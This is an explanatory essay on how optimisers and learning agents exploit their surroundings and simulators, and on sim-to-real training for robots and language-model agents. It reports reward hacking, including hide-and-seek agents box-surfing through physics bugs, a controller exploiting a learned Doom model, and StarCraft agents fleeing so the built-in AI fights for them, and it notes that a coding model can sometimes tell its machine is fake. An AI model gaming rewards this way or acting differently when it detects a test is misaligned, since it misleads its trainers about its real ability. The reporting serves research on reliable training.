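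Some of the true oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron at a nearby workbench. Unplugging it apparently sent a tiny disturbance through the mains filters and the laboratory power supply, and this stopped the oscillation. The oscillators worked just as well with the iron off if the experimenter loaded them again, so they did not depend on it in the way the radios depended on the PCs. Once stopped, such a circuit would restart only if the switches closed in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that it needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that no other order produced.

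Stoica and colleagues had similar trouble with charge left by the previous candidate, mainly in circuits with floating gates, which are transistor gates with no proper connection to drain the charge. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of the NASA antenna group says that experimenters sometimes power a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and that many of the most promising circuits stop working when they repair the wire.

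The NOT gate and the oscillators near the soldering iron did what the experimenter wanted as long as nothing in the room changed, but the radios never did the task. Both kinds of circuit score well, so a fitness score cannot distinguish them.

### A new kind of sensor

Bird and Layzell wrote mainly about the radios because they thought the radios were relevant to a question in biology and robotics: how can an organism come to sense something that none of its ancestors could? Researchers had used evolutionary algorithms to choose the number and arrangement of a robot's sensors, but they had always supplied the types of sensor themselves.

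Natural evolution often builds new sense organs from parts that did something else. The bones of the mammalian middle ear evolved from bones that supported the gills of fish and later the jaw. The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who uses whatever is available. Similarly, a copper track and an open switch on the motherboard became parts of a receiver.

Bird and Layzell argue that developing a new sensor is practically impossible in a simulation, because the programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes a sensor's state. Nobody can include every stimulus, so the programmer includes those that seem relevant, and evolution can use only those. Someone simulating ten transistors would have had no reason to include radio waves from a computer across the room, so no simulated circuit could have become a radio. They conclude that a device can develop a new sensor only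 if it exists in the physical world and its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of influence.

They knew of only one earlier device that met these conditions, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it carried more current and kept growing, while threads without current dissolved. When the device behaved as Pask wanted, he increased the current supply, which allowed more growth, but he did not specify what should grow. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetism and chemical changes, and any of these could affect the behaviour that Pask rewarded with more current. In about half a day, he trained one device to distinguish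 a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Others responded to magnetic fields or to acidity.

The comparison between Pask's device and the radio is looser than Bird and Layzell suggest. Pask rewarded his device for telling sounds apart, and its responses depended on those sounds. Layzell's formula did not include radio waves, which makes the circuit's use of them more surprising, but the circuit only passed on what it received. It had the parts of a sensor but did not do what a sensor usually does, which is to let a system's behaviour depend on its surroundings.

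Their claim about simulation is stronger. Once they knew about the oscilloscope, they added a resistor to a SPICE simulation in its place, and the simulated NOT gate worked. So a simulator can reproduce such an effect after somebody has found it, but their argument is about discovering it. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, accepts that simulated organisms cannot evolve ways of interacting beyond those the designer provides. He attributes this to the rigid line that most such programs draw between organism and environment, and he discusses a model with a less rigid one. According to *Metasensor* (2024), sensor evolution in robotics still often amounts to combining items from the designer's library. The limit therefore seems to have lasted in practice, although that doesn't prove that no simulation could overcome it.

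### The radio as a warning

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the same experiment as a warning in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 cases, from board games to language models, in which AI systems surprised their builders. They conclude from the radio that once a search runs in the real world, anything that can influence the score may become part of the solution, including wiring, stray signals and people. They call for great care and constant vigilance in deploying learning systems because nobody can list these influences beforehand.

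Their account is a little more dramatic than the original. They describe a single circuit with a near-perfect score, but Bird and Layzell report "some" circuits with good scores. They also say that Layzell left out the capacitors to force evolution into an unusual solution, while the reason given in the 2002 paper is that capacitors are hard to put on a chip.

The optimistic and cautionary readings both start from the fact that nobody could have listed in advance what the circuits would respond to. This is useful to someone looking for new sensors but a nuisance to someone who needs an oscillator. Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms that specialise because their habitat never changes, and they admit that such circuits do not always work elsewhere. Layzell told Salon that he had reacted to the radio with "a mixture of respect and humor". An oscilloscope revealed the radio,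 and it did no harm, so the experiment is good evidence that a search can use its surroundings but much weaker evidence about the danger of a system that uses people.

### Hide-and-seek in a physics engine

Programs also contain possibilities that their designers overlook. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a program that simulates moving bodies. Each team had one to three agents, who could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

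After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building. The researchers expected this to be the last development, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers began to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

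This "box surfing" worked because the program let agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent grabbed the box beneath it and moved, the box came along. A real person standing on a box can't push it along like this, because they need something else to push against. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

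In the first version of the arena, which had no boundary, hiders could pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far out. Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall. Packt Hub, citing OpenAI's account of the project, reports that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Box surfing was possible because the designers hadn't considered this case when they wrote one of the rules, while the ramp tricks exploited the way MuJoCo calculates contact between objects. OpenAI's *emergent tool use* remarks that agents quite often find ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

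Newer agents need less practice to find such strategies. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the game with one hider and one seeker, using a pretrained model that can reason about what happened and revise its approach. These agents quickly began using tools and counter-strategies like those seen in 2019.

The tricks qualify Bird and Layzell's argument about simulation. A programmer fixes every possible interaction in advance, as they say, but may not know all of them. The movement rule allowed box surfing from the start, but the agents took hundreds of millions of games to find it. A simulated agent can therefore discover new uses for the forces in the program, though it cannot discover radio waves if the program doesn't simulate them.

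### Fireballs in a learned game

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings to imitate an environment. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a level of the computer game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The player scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

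One network learned from recordings of random play to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. A second learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. The second network could then replace the game, and an evolutionary algorithm trained a small controller entirely inside it.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that prevented the monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Movement has no such effects in the real game. The network had only approximated the game's rules, and its predictions were least reliable in situations that were rare in the recordings. The controller could also see the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

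They added randomness to make such flaws harder to exploit. The network predicted a range of possible next states, and a setting called temperature controlled how widely it sampled from them. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
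| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, because the network could not switch to predicting a fireball. The fall from 2,086 to 193 therefore reflects a fault in the model more than an exploit the controller found.

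At 1.15 the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one. Increasing the randomness further lowered the average but made the results more consistent. Lohn's group had used the same principle with its simulated antennas.

### How people find the exploits

A simulator exploit depends on an error in the simulator, so it usually stops working in the real environment, where a single trial may expose it. The simulated score doesn't reveal the problem, since 2,086 out of 2,100 looks like mastery. A smaller drop in performance on transfer is harder to interpret, because it may come from an exploit or from ordinary errors in the model. Some policies are never tested outside the simulator. Nobody tried to build the hide-and-seek arena, so the researchers had to notice the tricks from how the agents and boxes moved.

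The radio would have passed a trial on real hardware, because it had always run on real hardware. It would presumably have kept scoring well in the same laboratory as long as the PCs were on, so repeating the test would only have confirmed the score. A different kind of measurement, looking directly at the waveform, exposed the radio. This didn't help with the NOT gate, because the oscilloscope Layzell used to inspect the gate was also the part that made it work. He found the problem only by noticing that the circuit diagram made no sense.

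When a hardware exploit fails, the cause may be something nobody considered part of the experiment, such as a computer across the room. In a simulator the cause is in the program, and the experimenter can usually replay the failure exactly and then change a rule. A learned model is harder to repair because it has no written rule to change for things like the fireballs in a game, which is one reason to add randomness instead.

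Like the radio, software agents can score well by using a competent system around them if the training program controls only part of a larger program. Dharna and colleagues report a case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which agents were learning to win small battles. The agents discovered that if they left the area where the training program controlled them, the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Their rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles.

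Varying the conditions during evolution, as Thompson did, would catch many hardware exploits. His list of factors included a circuit's electronic surroundings and the load on its output, which would cover the PCs and the oscilloscope. The oscillators near the soldering iron depended on the order in which switches close, which was not on his list.

Testing the circuits in a simulator too, as mixtrinsic evolution does, would have eliminated the radios, but probably also the ten true oscillators, which did not oscillate in simulation either. A low score in the simulator shows only that a circuit uses something the simulator does not model. To check whether the circuit produces the oscillation itself, someone has to switch off the computers in the room and look at the output again.

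## What robotics learned from the same choice

In the early 1990s, several researchers were evolving robot controllers in simulation. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". He argued that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they are meant to measure, and that real-world dynamics are very hard to simulate.

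Evolving controllers on real robots was slow. One group needed 65 hours, at 39 minutes a generation, to evolve a controller that moved a small robot around without collisions. Batteries also run down, parts break, and somebody has to put the robot back at the start of each trial. But a simulator good enough to avoid Brooks's problem might run slower than the robot itself, or take more time to build than it saved.

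Much of the work on this problem came from Sussex. Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey had joined Thompson in arguing for tests on real hardware. They were also working there with Nick Jakobi to find out when a simulated robot could be used instead of a real one.

### The right amount of noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real robot moved and what its sensors returned, and fitted equations to the results. To simulate a reading, for example, the program traced ten rays from the sensor and calculated

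I = Σ cos βᵢ × (a/dᵢ² + b),

where dᵢ is the distance to the nearest object along ray i, βᵢ is the angle of the ray, and a and b are constants from the measurements.

They evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task they did five runs with no noise in the simulation, five with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and five with double that amount. They then loaded the networks onto the real Khepera and scored each one out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and again out of ten for how closely the real robot matched that behaviour.

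| Task and noise level | Average mark for behaviour | Average mark for match with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, no noise | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacles, measured noise | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacles, double noise | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Lamp, no noise | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lamp, measured noise | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Lamp, double noise | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Each condition had only five runs, and the researchers assigned the scores themselves. The individual failures are more convincing because their causes are clear. One controller from a noiseless simulation had learned to turn exactly ninety degrees every time, which kept it circling the arena without a collision. The real robot's turns were never that exact, so it drifted off its circuit and ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

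Too much simulated noise produced an odder failure. One lamp-seeking robot used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels. In the simulation with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. This seldom happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall.

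Evolution had used the noise as a component, much as Layzell's radio circuits used the computers in the laboratory. So adding noise to a simulator is no safeguard if the controller can rely on that noise. Jakobi and colleagues thought their results showed that simulation could work for simple cases, but they chose a robot that was easy to simulate and still expected to need real-world evolution for harder cases.

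### Minimal simulations

Two years later, Jakobi (1997) went further in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, arguing that a crude simulator can still produce controllers that work, provided the experimenter controls what they can depend on.

The experimenter lists the interactions between robot and world that are sufficient for the task, which Jakobi called the base set, and models only these. The simulation's other features are arbitrary, included only because the program needs some value for them. The experimenter varies them so much between trials that no controller can rely on them and still score well every time. The modelled interactions also vary between trials, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong. A controller that succeeds in every trial should tolerate the difference between the model and the real robot.

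The simulator's behavior has to vary from one trial to the next. Suppose a real sensor pointed at a dark wall returns something between 0 and 13, and nobody knows how the readings are distributed. If the simulator always returns 7, evolution may produce controllers that work only with that reading. If it draws a new random number at every step, controllers may come to depend on the flicker, as the lamp-seeker did. When readings are constant in some trials and flicker in others, a controller can rely only on their being between 0 and 13.

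Jakobi's first test was a T-shaped maze. The Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction, by which time the light was behind it. His program simulated two separate corridors instead of the maze. The robot drove down an endless straight corridor, and the program then moved it instantly to the middle of the second, turned ninety degrees to face a side wall. To a robot that can sense only about eight centimetres, this resembles arriving at a junction, except that there is a solid wall behind it where the first corridor should be. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width and length and the robot's starting angle. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

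Evolution took about four hours on a workstation and covered the equivalent of more than 17 months of trials on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one of the resulting networks onto the Khepera and ran it 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it turned the correct way every time. The narrowest maze was 11 centimetres wide and the simulated corridors were all at least 13, so the controller also worked in a corridor narrower than any it had evolved in.

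Jakobi's second test used a camera robot hanging from a gantry, which had to find a white triangle and ignore a white square while disco lights played on the walls. The robot's mirror was warped and its motors often jammed. A controller evolved in a simulation built on the same principles reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was standing in front of the lights.

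He reports that this was significantly better than any controller previously evolved for the gantry, including those from an earlier experiment on the same shape task. But he first tried the neural networks from that experiment, and replaced them with a different kind after repeated runs failed in his randomised simulation. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. The failed runs also show that a controller is harder to find when it must cope with many versions of the world instead of one. If the variation is too wide, the search finds nothing.

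Jakobi acknowledged another drawback, that evolution in a minimal simulation cannot use anything the experimenter has not thought of. He cited Thompson's tone discriminator as the example of what this rules out. For a robot meant to work in more than one room, this limit is mostly an advantage.

*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) used a different shortcut to evolve walking controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. A full simulation would have had to predict what happens when legs collide or the belly drags on the floor. Jakobi left out those predictions because neither event happens when the robot walks properly. His program added up the movement of the legs on each side, giving more weight to legs nearer the ground, and subtracted a penalty if the robot was unstable or dragged its belly. The results were very inaccurate for robots that walked badly, but those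 controllers had low scores and would never be used. After about 14 hours of computing, equivalent to 11 weeks of real trials, the best controllers walked, turned away from obstacles and backed off after a bump.

He gives no measurements of the real robot's performance and calls its success a "bald statement of fact". He warns that the shortcut works only if someone can say in advance what success will look like and success is easier to simulate than failure. Thompson could not have met the first condition with his tone circuit, since he did not know how a successful one would work.

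A robot's controller can be real while its surroundings are simulated. In 2020 Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, a Sussex group that included Thompson and Husbands, evolved controllers on a real transistor array connected to a simulated robot, as Thompson had done with Mr Chips. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* reports that the circuits then drove the physical robot to visual targets with no loss of performance, although the robot's camera was deliberately poor. The group used the real chip because analogue electronics are hard to model, and fitted the simulated movements and infrared readings to careful measurements, as Jakobi had.

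### Predicting what will transfer

Experimenters could also evolve controllers in simulation first and finish on the robot. Stefano Nolfi and colleagues did this in the mid-1990s. Their controllers transferred badly to a Khepera robot but performed well after a few more generations of evolution on it. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* suggests that this combination may be the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

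Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, objected that Jakobi had given no general method for deciding what to randomise or by how much, so each new simulator needs a lot of trial and error. They instead left the simulator as it was and used real trials to learn where it could be trusted.

Their robot had four legs and eight motors, and only two numbers, p₁ and p₂, determined its gait. The angle of motor i at time t was

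(5π/12) × dirᵢ × p₁ − (5π/12) × p₂ × sin(2πt − φᵢ),

where dirᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the leg, and φᵢ makes the upper and lower motors of a leg move out of step. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits from simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres there and 411 on the real robot. The real distances also varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred well and others hardly moved.

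Because only two numbers varied, the team could map nearly all the possible gaits, testing 5,500 on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator had four main regions of high scores. The real robot apparently had one, which partly overlapped one of the simulator's. Many gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, making them about as good as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore reliable for some gaits and useless for others, especially fast, unstable ones and those in which the feet slipped.

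Running 5,500 real trials for each new problem is impractical, so the method estimates the reliable region from about ten. After each real trial, the program measures how far the robot's path differed from the simulated one. To predict the mismatch for an untested gait, it takes a weighted average of the measured ones, giving most weight to gaits that looked similar in simulation. Similarity depends on distance covered, average body height and final heading. The genetic algorithm then looks for gaits with both a high simulated score and a small predicted mismatch. Every 20 generations, the program runs a real trial of the gait most different from the others to improve the predictions.

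The team compared their method with evolving directly on the robot for 20 trials, evolving in simulation alone, adjusting the simulated winner on the robot, and using a few real trials to predict the score itself. Of these methods, theirs produced the gaits that went furthest on the real robot, and these gaits behaved much as they had in simulation. It missed the best gait, which could cover about 1,500 millimetres, because it avoids behaviours the simulator might get wrong.

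Predicting the mismatch worked better than predicting the score, and the reason probably applies more widely. A program that predicts distance has to learn the mechanics of legged robots from a few trials, while one that predicts mismatch may only need to learn that the simulator is unreliable for bouncing gaits. In mixtrinsic evolution, by contrast, a hardware test affects only the score of the circuit tested, so the search learns nothing explicit about where the simulator is wrong.

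A problem with only two parameters is easy, though, and a short list of numbers may not describe a more complicated robot's behaviour well enough to predict anything. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, later applied the same idea to a small humanoid, using a search that balanced predicted transfer against several other measures of good walking.

### Domain randomisation

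Jakobi's approach, which researchers now call domain randomisation, returned on a much larger scale once robots began to use reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Before each simulated attempt, the program picks random values, within chosen ranges, for settings such as friction, masses, motor strength, delays and the colours in the camera image. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over both these random settings and chance events during the attempt. Jakobi's fitness score, an average over eight or ten randomised trials, estimated the same kind of quantity from a small sample.

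OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known example. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a human-like hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another without dropping it, using a policy trained only in simulation. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row when the policy had trained with all the randomisation, and 0 when it had trained with none. Because the task, hand and training method were the same, this is much cleaner evidence for randomisation than Jakobi's comparison on the gantry. Randomisation did require more computing time, since the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to match the performance in simulation that it reached in about three years without it.

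The hand's policy also had a memory, and policies with memory did better than those without. Such a policy can detect from the first few movements whether the block is slippery and adjust its grip. Jakobi had wanted controllers to ignore whatever varied, but a policy with memory can measure it. A year later OpenAI had the same hand turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using a program that automatically widened the ranges as the policy improved. The hand completed moderately scrambled cubes in 60 per cent of attempts and the hardest ones in 20 per cent.

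### Real practice and mixed data

Training in simulation has worked best for walking. A legged robot consists of a few rigid parts, and usually only its feet touch anything. The policy can correct small errors at the next step, and the simulator can calculate the reward directly from the robot's speed and posture. Simulated falls do no damage, and a single graphics processor can run thousands of robots at once. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for real humanoids in about 15 minutes.

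Simulation isn't essential even here. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine showed in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) that a four-legged robot could learn to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes of real practice. The time fell from 65 hours in the 1990s because newer algorithms learn more from each trial. But a heavy humanoid, unlike a light robot dog, can't fall over many times without significant damage.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, a fraction of a millimetre or a little extra friction decides whether it goes in. Cloth is even harder to simulate, because its shape takes thousands of numbers to describe and it folds against itself. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore used only real robot arms for training. A person watched and took over when the robot was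 about to fail, and a separate network judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time at jobs such as assembling computer parts. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that only imitated human demonstrations.

The company Physical Intelligence took a similar approach to longer tasks in 2025, including folding laundry and making espresso. Its policy, π*0.6, learned first from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number finished per hour and roughly halved the failures. Both comparisons show how much practice adds to imitation. Neither included a policy trained in simulation, so they do not show that simulation would have done worse.

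Studies that mix simulated and real data come closer to a fair test, because they can vary only the amount of simulated data while keeping the robot, the network and the real demonstrations the same. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri et al., 2025) found that adding simulated demonstrations improved performance on real handling tasks by an average of 38 per cent, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real scene.

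Wei and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of simulated and real data more systematically in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing from Pixels*. Guided by cameras, their robot had to push an object across a table into a marked position. Simulated data helped most when real data was scarce. Adding more simulated data brought further gains up to a limit, and adding more real data raised that limit. Errors in the simulated physics seemed to matter more than unrealistic images, which makes sense because friction determines how a pushed object slides.

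They also found that a small visual difference between simulated and real scenes helped. The best policies had learned to tell the two apart, apparently because the same push has slightly different effects in each, and a policy that can distinguish them can adjust its push to suit. Jakobi had tried to make simulation and reality indistinguishable to the controller, which was sensible for a controller trained only in simulation. A policy that also trains on real examples can learn the difference.

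## Training software agents on live systems, copies and simulations

Friction and cloth make a robot's surroundings hard to simulate. A software agent acts on other programs, and anyone with a program's files can make a copy that behaves the same way, which nobody can do with a chip. But software agents also deal with things their trainers cannot copy, such as commercial search engines, websites that change every day and the people who assign the agent's work. For these, the trainers must use the real thing or build an imitation.

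### How a language model learns to act

A language model produces only text, so engineers turn it into an agent by treating some of that text as commands. Software around the model runs each command and adds the result to what the model reads next. A coding agent might edit a file, run the program's tests and read the error messages. An agent that answers questions searches the web and opens some of the results. An office agent might read a web page and click buttons to change an order.

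Training starts from an existing language model, which attempts thousands of tasks. Often the only reward comes at the end of an attempt. For questions with short answers, a common formula is

reward = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the agent's answer + words in the correct answer).

If the correct answer is "London, England", the answer "London" scores 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. Extra guesses increase the denominator, so a long list of cities would score lower.

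A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0. The successful attempt gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the words and commands in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore want tasks that the current model can do some of the time.

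### Three environments and three meanings of "realistic"

In a live environment, a search agent uses a real search engine and reads real web pages on the internet. *WebHarbor* (2026) provides a copied environment, with duplicates of 153 websites and 3,518 tasks. Agents can log in to the copied sites and make changes that last until somebody resets the site. In a simulated environment, a second language model might read the agent's query and make up the search results.

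Some environments fall between a copy and a simulation. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent writes a working replacement for a real site from screenshots. The replacement has similar pages and buttons but different code, and the paper states that the two sites are not identical.

People who call an environment realistic may mean that its responses are faithful, so that a click or a query has the same result as on the real system. They may also mean that it offers the variety of situations the agent will meet at work, or that the agent's actions have real consequences. For example, an agent that practises refunds on an exact copy of a shop's software gets faithful responses, but it meets little variety if every practice customer has the order number ready, and its actions have no real consequences because no money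 changes hands.

### The case for live training

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems have nearly used up the best human writing and that imitating people cannot take them far beyond what people know. In their proposal, agents would learn from their own actions over months or years. The rewards would be "grounded", meaning they measure the effects of those actions. If an expert grades a health assistant's advice, the assistant cannot learn to give better advice unless the expert recognises that it is better. A reward based on the user's sleep and resting heart rate doesn't have this limit. The user would still set the goal, and their satisfaction would help correct the reward over time.

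Silver and Sutton say that the reinforcement learning systems that mastered chess, Go and video games did so in simulators and never moved on to open-ended real problems. They mainly argue that a grounded reward has to come from consequences that actually happened. But they also expect agents to plan with a learned model of the world, and one of their examples of a grounded reward comes from a simulator of materials, so they don't reject simulators. Their essay reports no experiments comparing training in simulators with training on real problems.

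In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent on the live web, starting from a language model with seven billion parameters. They removed training questions that the model could already answer without searching, which left 80,000. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could include ten commands, so a single step could send about 40,000 requests.

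The team needed fifty servers to handle this traffic. Some websites blocked the program or sent back irrelevant text, and search providers limited the number of requests per second. To save money, the team stored search results and reused them if the same query came up again within about a week, so even this live environment was partly recorded.

Zheng and colleagues tested the live-trained agent on seven sets of questions, with another language model judging the answers. Its clearest advantage was on Bamboogle, which needs information from outside Wikipedia, where it got 72.8 per cent right. Search-R1, an agent trained and tested on a stored copy of Wikipedia, got 57.6 per cent. R1-Searcher, which had also trained on stored documents, got 65.6 per cent when the researchers let it search online. On two sets whose answers are in Wikipedia, the live-trained agent led Search-R1 by less than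 two points.

Zheng and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that training on the real web is a "fundamental requirement" for capable research agents. The rival agents had different training questions and methods. They also say that R1-Searcher searched only Wikipedia and summarised the first three results, whereas their own agent could open any page it chose. Either restriction could explain their agent's seven-point lead on questions that Wikipedia doesn't fully cover.

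Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, goes further and trains on the reactions of its customers. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

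0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a better than 25 per cent chance.

Each update has to be calculated from reactions to the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users and collects the next batch of reactions within two hours. With more than 400 million requests a day, it has plenty of data. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from showing them fewer bad ones.

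Cursor later used this kind of training for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests for any loss of ability. When they compared versions on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The agent learns from real responses in situations as varied as the customers' work, but a bad edit wastes a user's time. The team did not give another version the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the results show that live training helped, but not that it was a better choice than simulation.

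The same team says that coding models learn mainly in simulated environments and that this has worked very well. They say they added live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. But in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says the training machines must resemble a user's as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes tell that it is running on a fake one.

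### A language model in place of Google

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, object to live search because it is expensive and nobody can control the quality of the results. They recorded a model's searches on a real engine and used the recordings to train a second model to write results in the same style. For each query, this simulator writes five snippets of about 30 words. One word in its instructions determines whether the snippets are useful or "noisy", meaning they lack the needed information. The instructions also include the question and its correct answer, so the simulator can write useful snippets about facts it doesn't know.

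Sun and colleagues made the search results worse as training went on. At step i of m, the probability of noisy results was

pᵢ = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (4^(i/m) − 1)/3,

where p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and end. For the model in the table below, the probability rose from 0 to 25 per cent and was still only about 8 per cent at the halfway point.

Sun and colleagues ran a much cleaner experiment than Zheng's. They used one model with three billion parameters and changed only where its search results came from during training. They then tested every version with live Google searches on seven sets of questions, counting only exact matches with a correct answer.

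| Source of search results in training | Average score on live Google (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8 |
| Language model with instructions only, 14 billion parameters | 31.5 |
| Simulator trained on recordings, 3 billion parameters | 30.5 |
| Simulator trained on recordings, 7 billion parameters | 33.5 |
| Simulator trained on recordings, 14 billion parameters | 34.5 |
| Google | 32.8 |

By one estimate, the 64,000 searches in a typical run would cost $586.70 on Google, while renting processors for the largest simulator would cost $70.80.

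Faithfulness can't explain why the best simulator did better than the search engine it imitates. In another run, Sun and colleagues kept the probability of noise at 50 per cent throughout, and the score fell to 32.6, about the same as with Google. They credit the best simulator's higher score to its gradual increase in difficulty. However, the gradual schedule also produced far less noise, averaging about 10 per cent, so the agent may have benefited from better search results instead. Both explanations depend on the trainers' control over the simulator. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error for the best simulator's lead of 1.7 points over Google, so it is safer to treat the two as equal.

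The simulator has the answer to every training question, an advantage that would not always be available. The questions also concern facts such as birthplaces and sequels, which a language model can write about convincingly. Looking something up changes almost nothing in the world, so the agent missed no real consequences by practising on an imitation.

### Simulating the whole environment

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system in which a language model predicts the result of each action, so the agent does not need to use real web pages during its main training. The paper lists several reasons for avoiding real systems. Every step takes time and money, few tasks are available, and feedback from changing websites is unreliable. Many sites also cannot be reset, and an action such as deleting an item may be impossible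 to undo.

DreamGym's simulator is first trained on recorded attempts at similar tasks. When the agent clicks a button, the simulator uses the task, the previous steps and a few similar recordings to generate written reasoning about what the click would do, then a short description of the next page. It also determines whether the agent earns a reward. The system keeps generating variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When rewards are 0 or 1, it measures a task's value by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when p is one half.

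Chen and colleagues compared this with training in what they call real environments. These are WebShop, an imitation online shop, ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebArena, a set of copied websites. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can stand in for another program, and says little about the live web. For one model with eight billion parameters, trained with GRPO, the success rates were:

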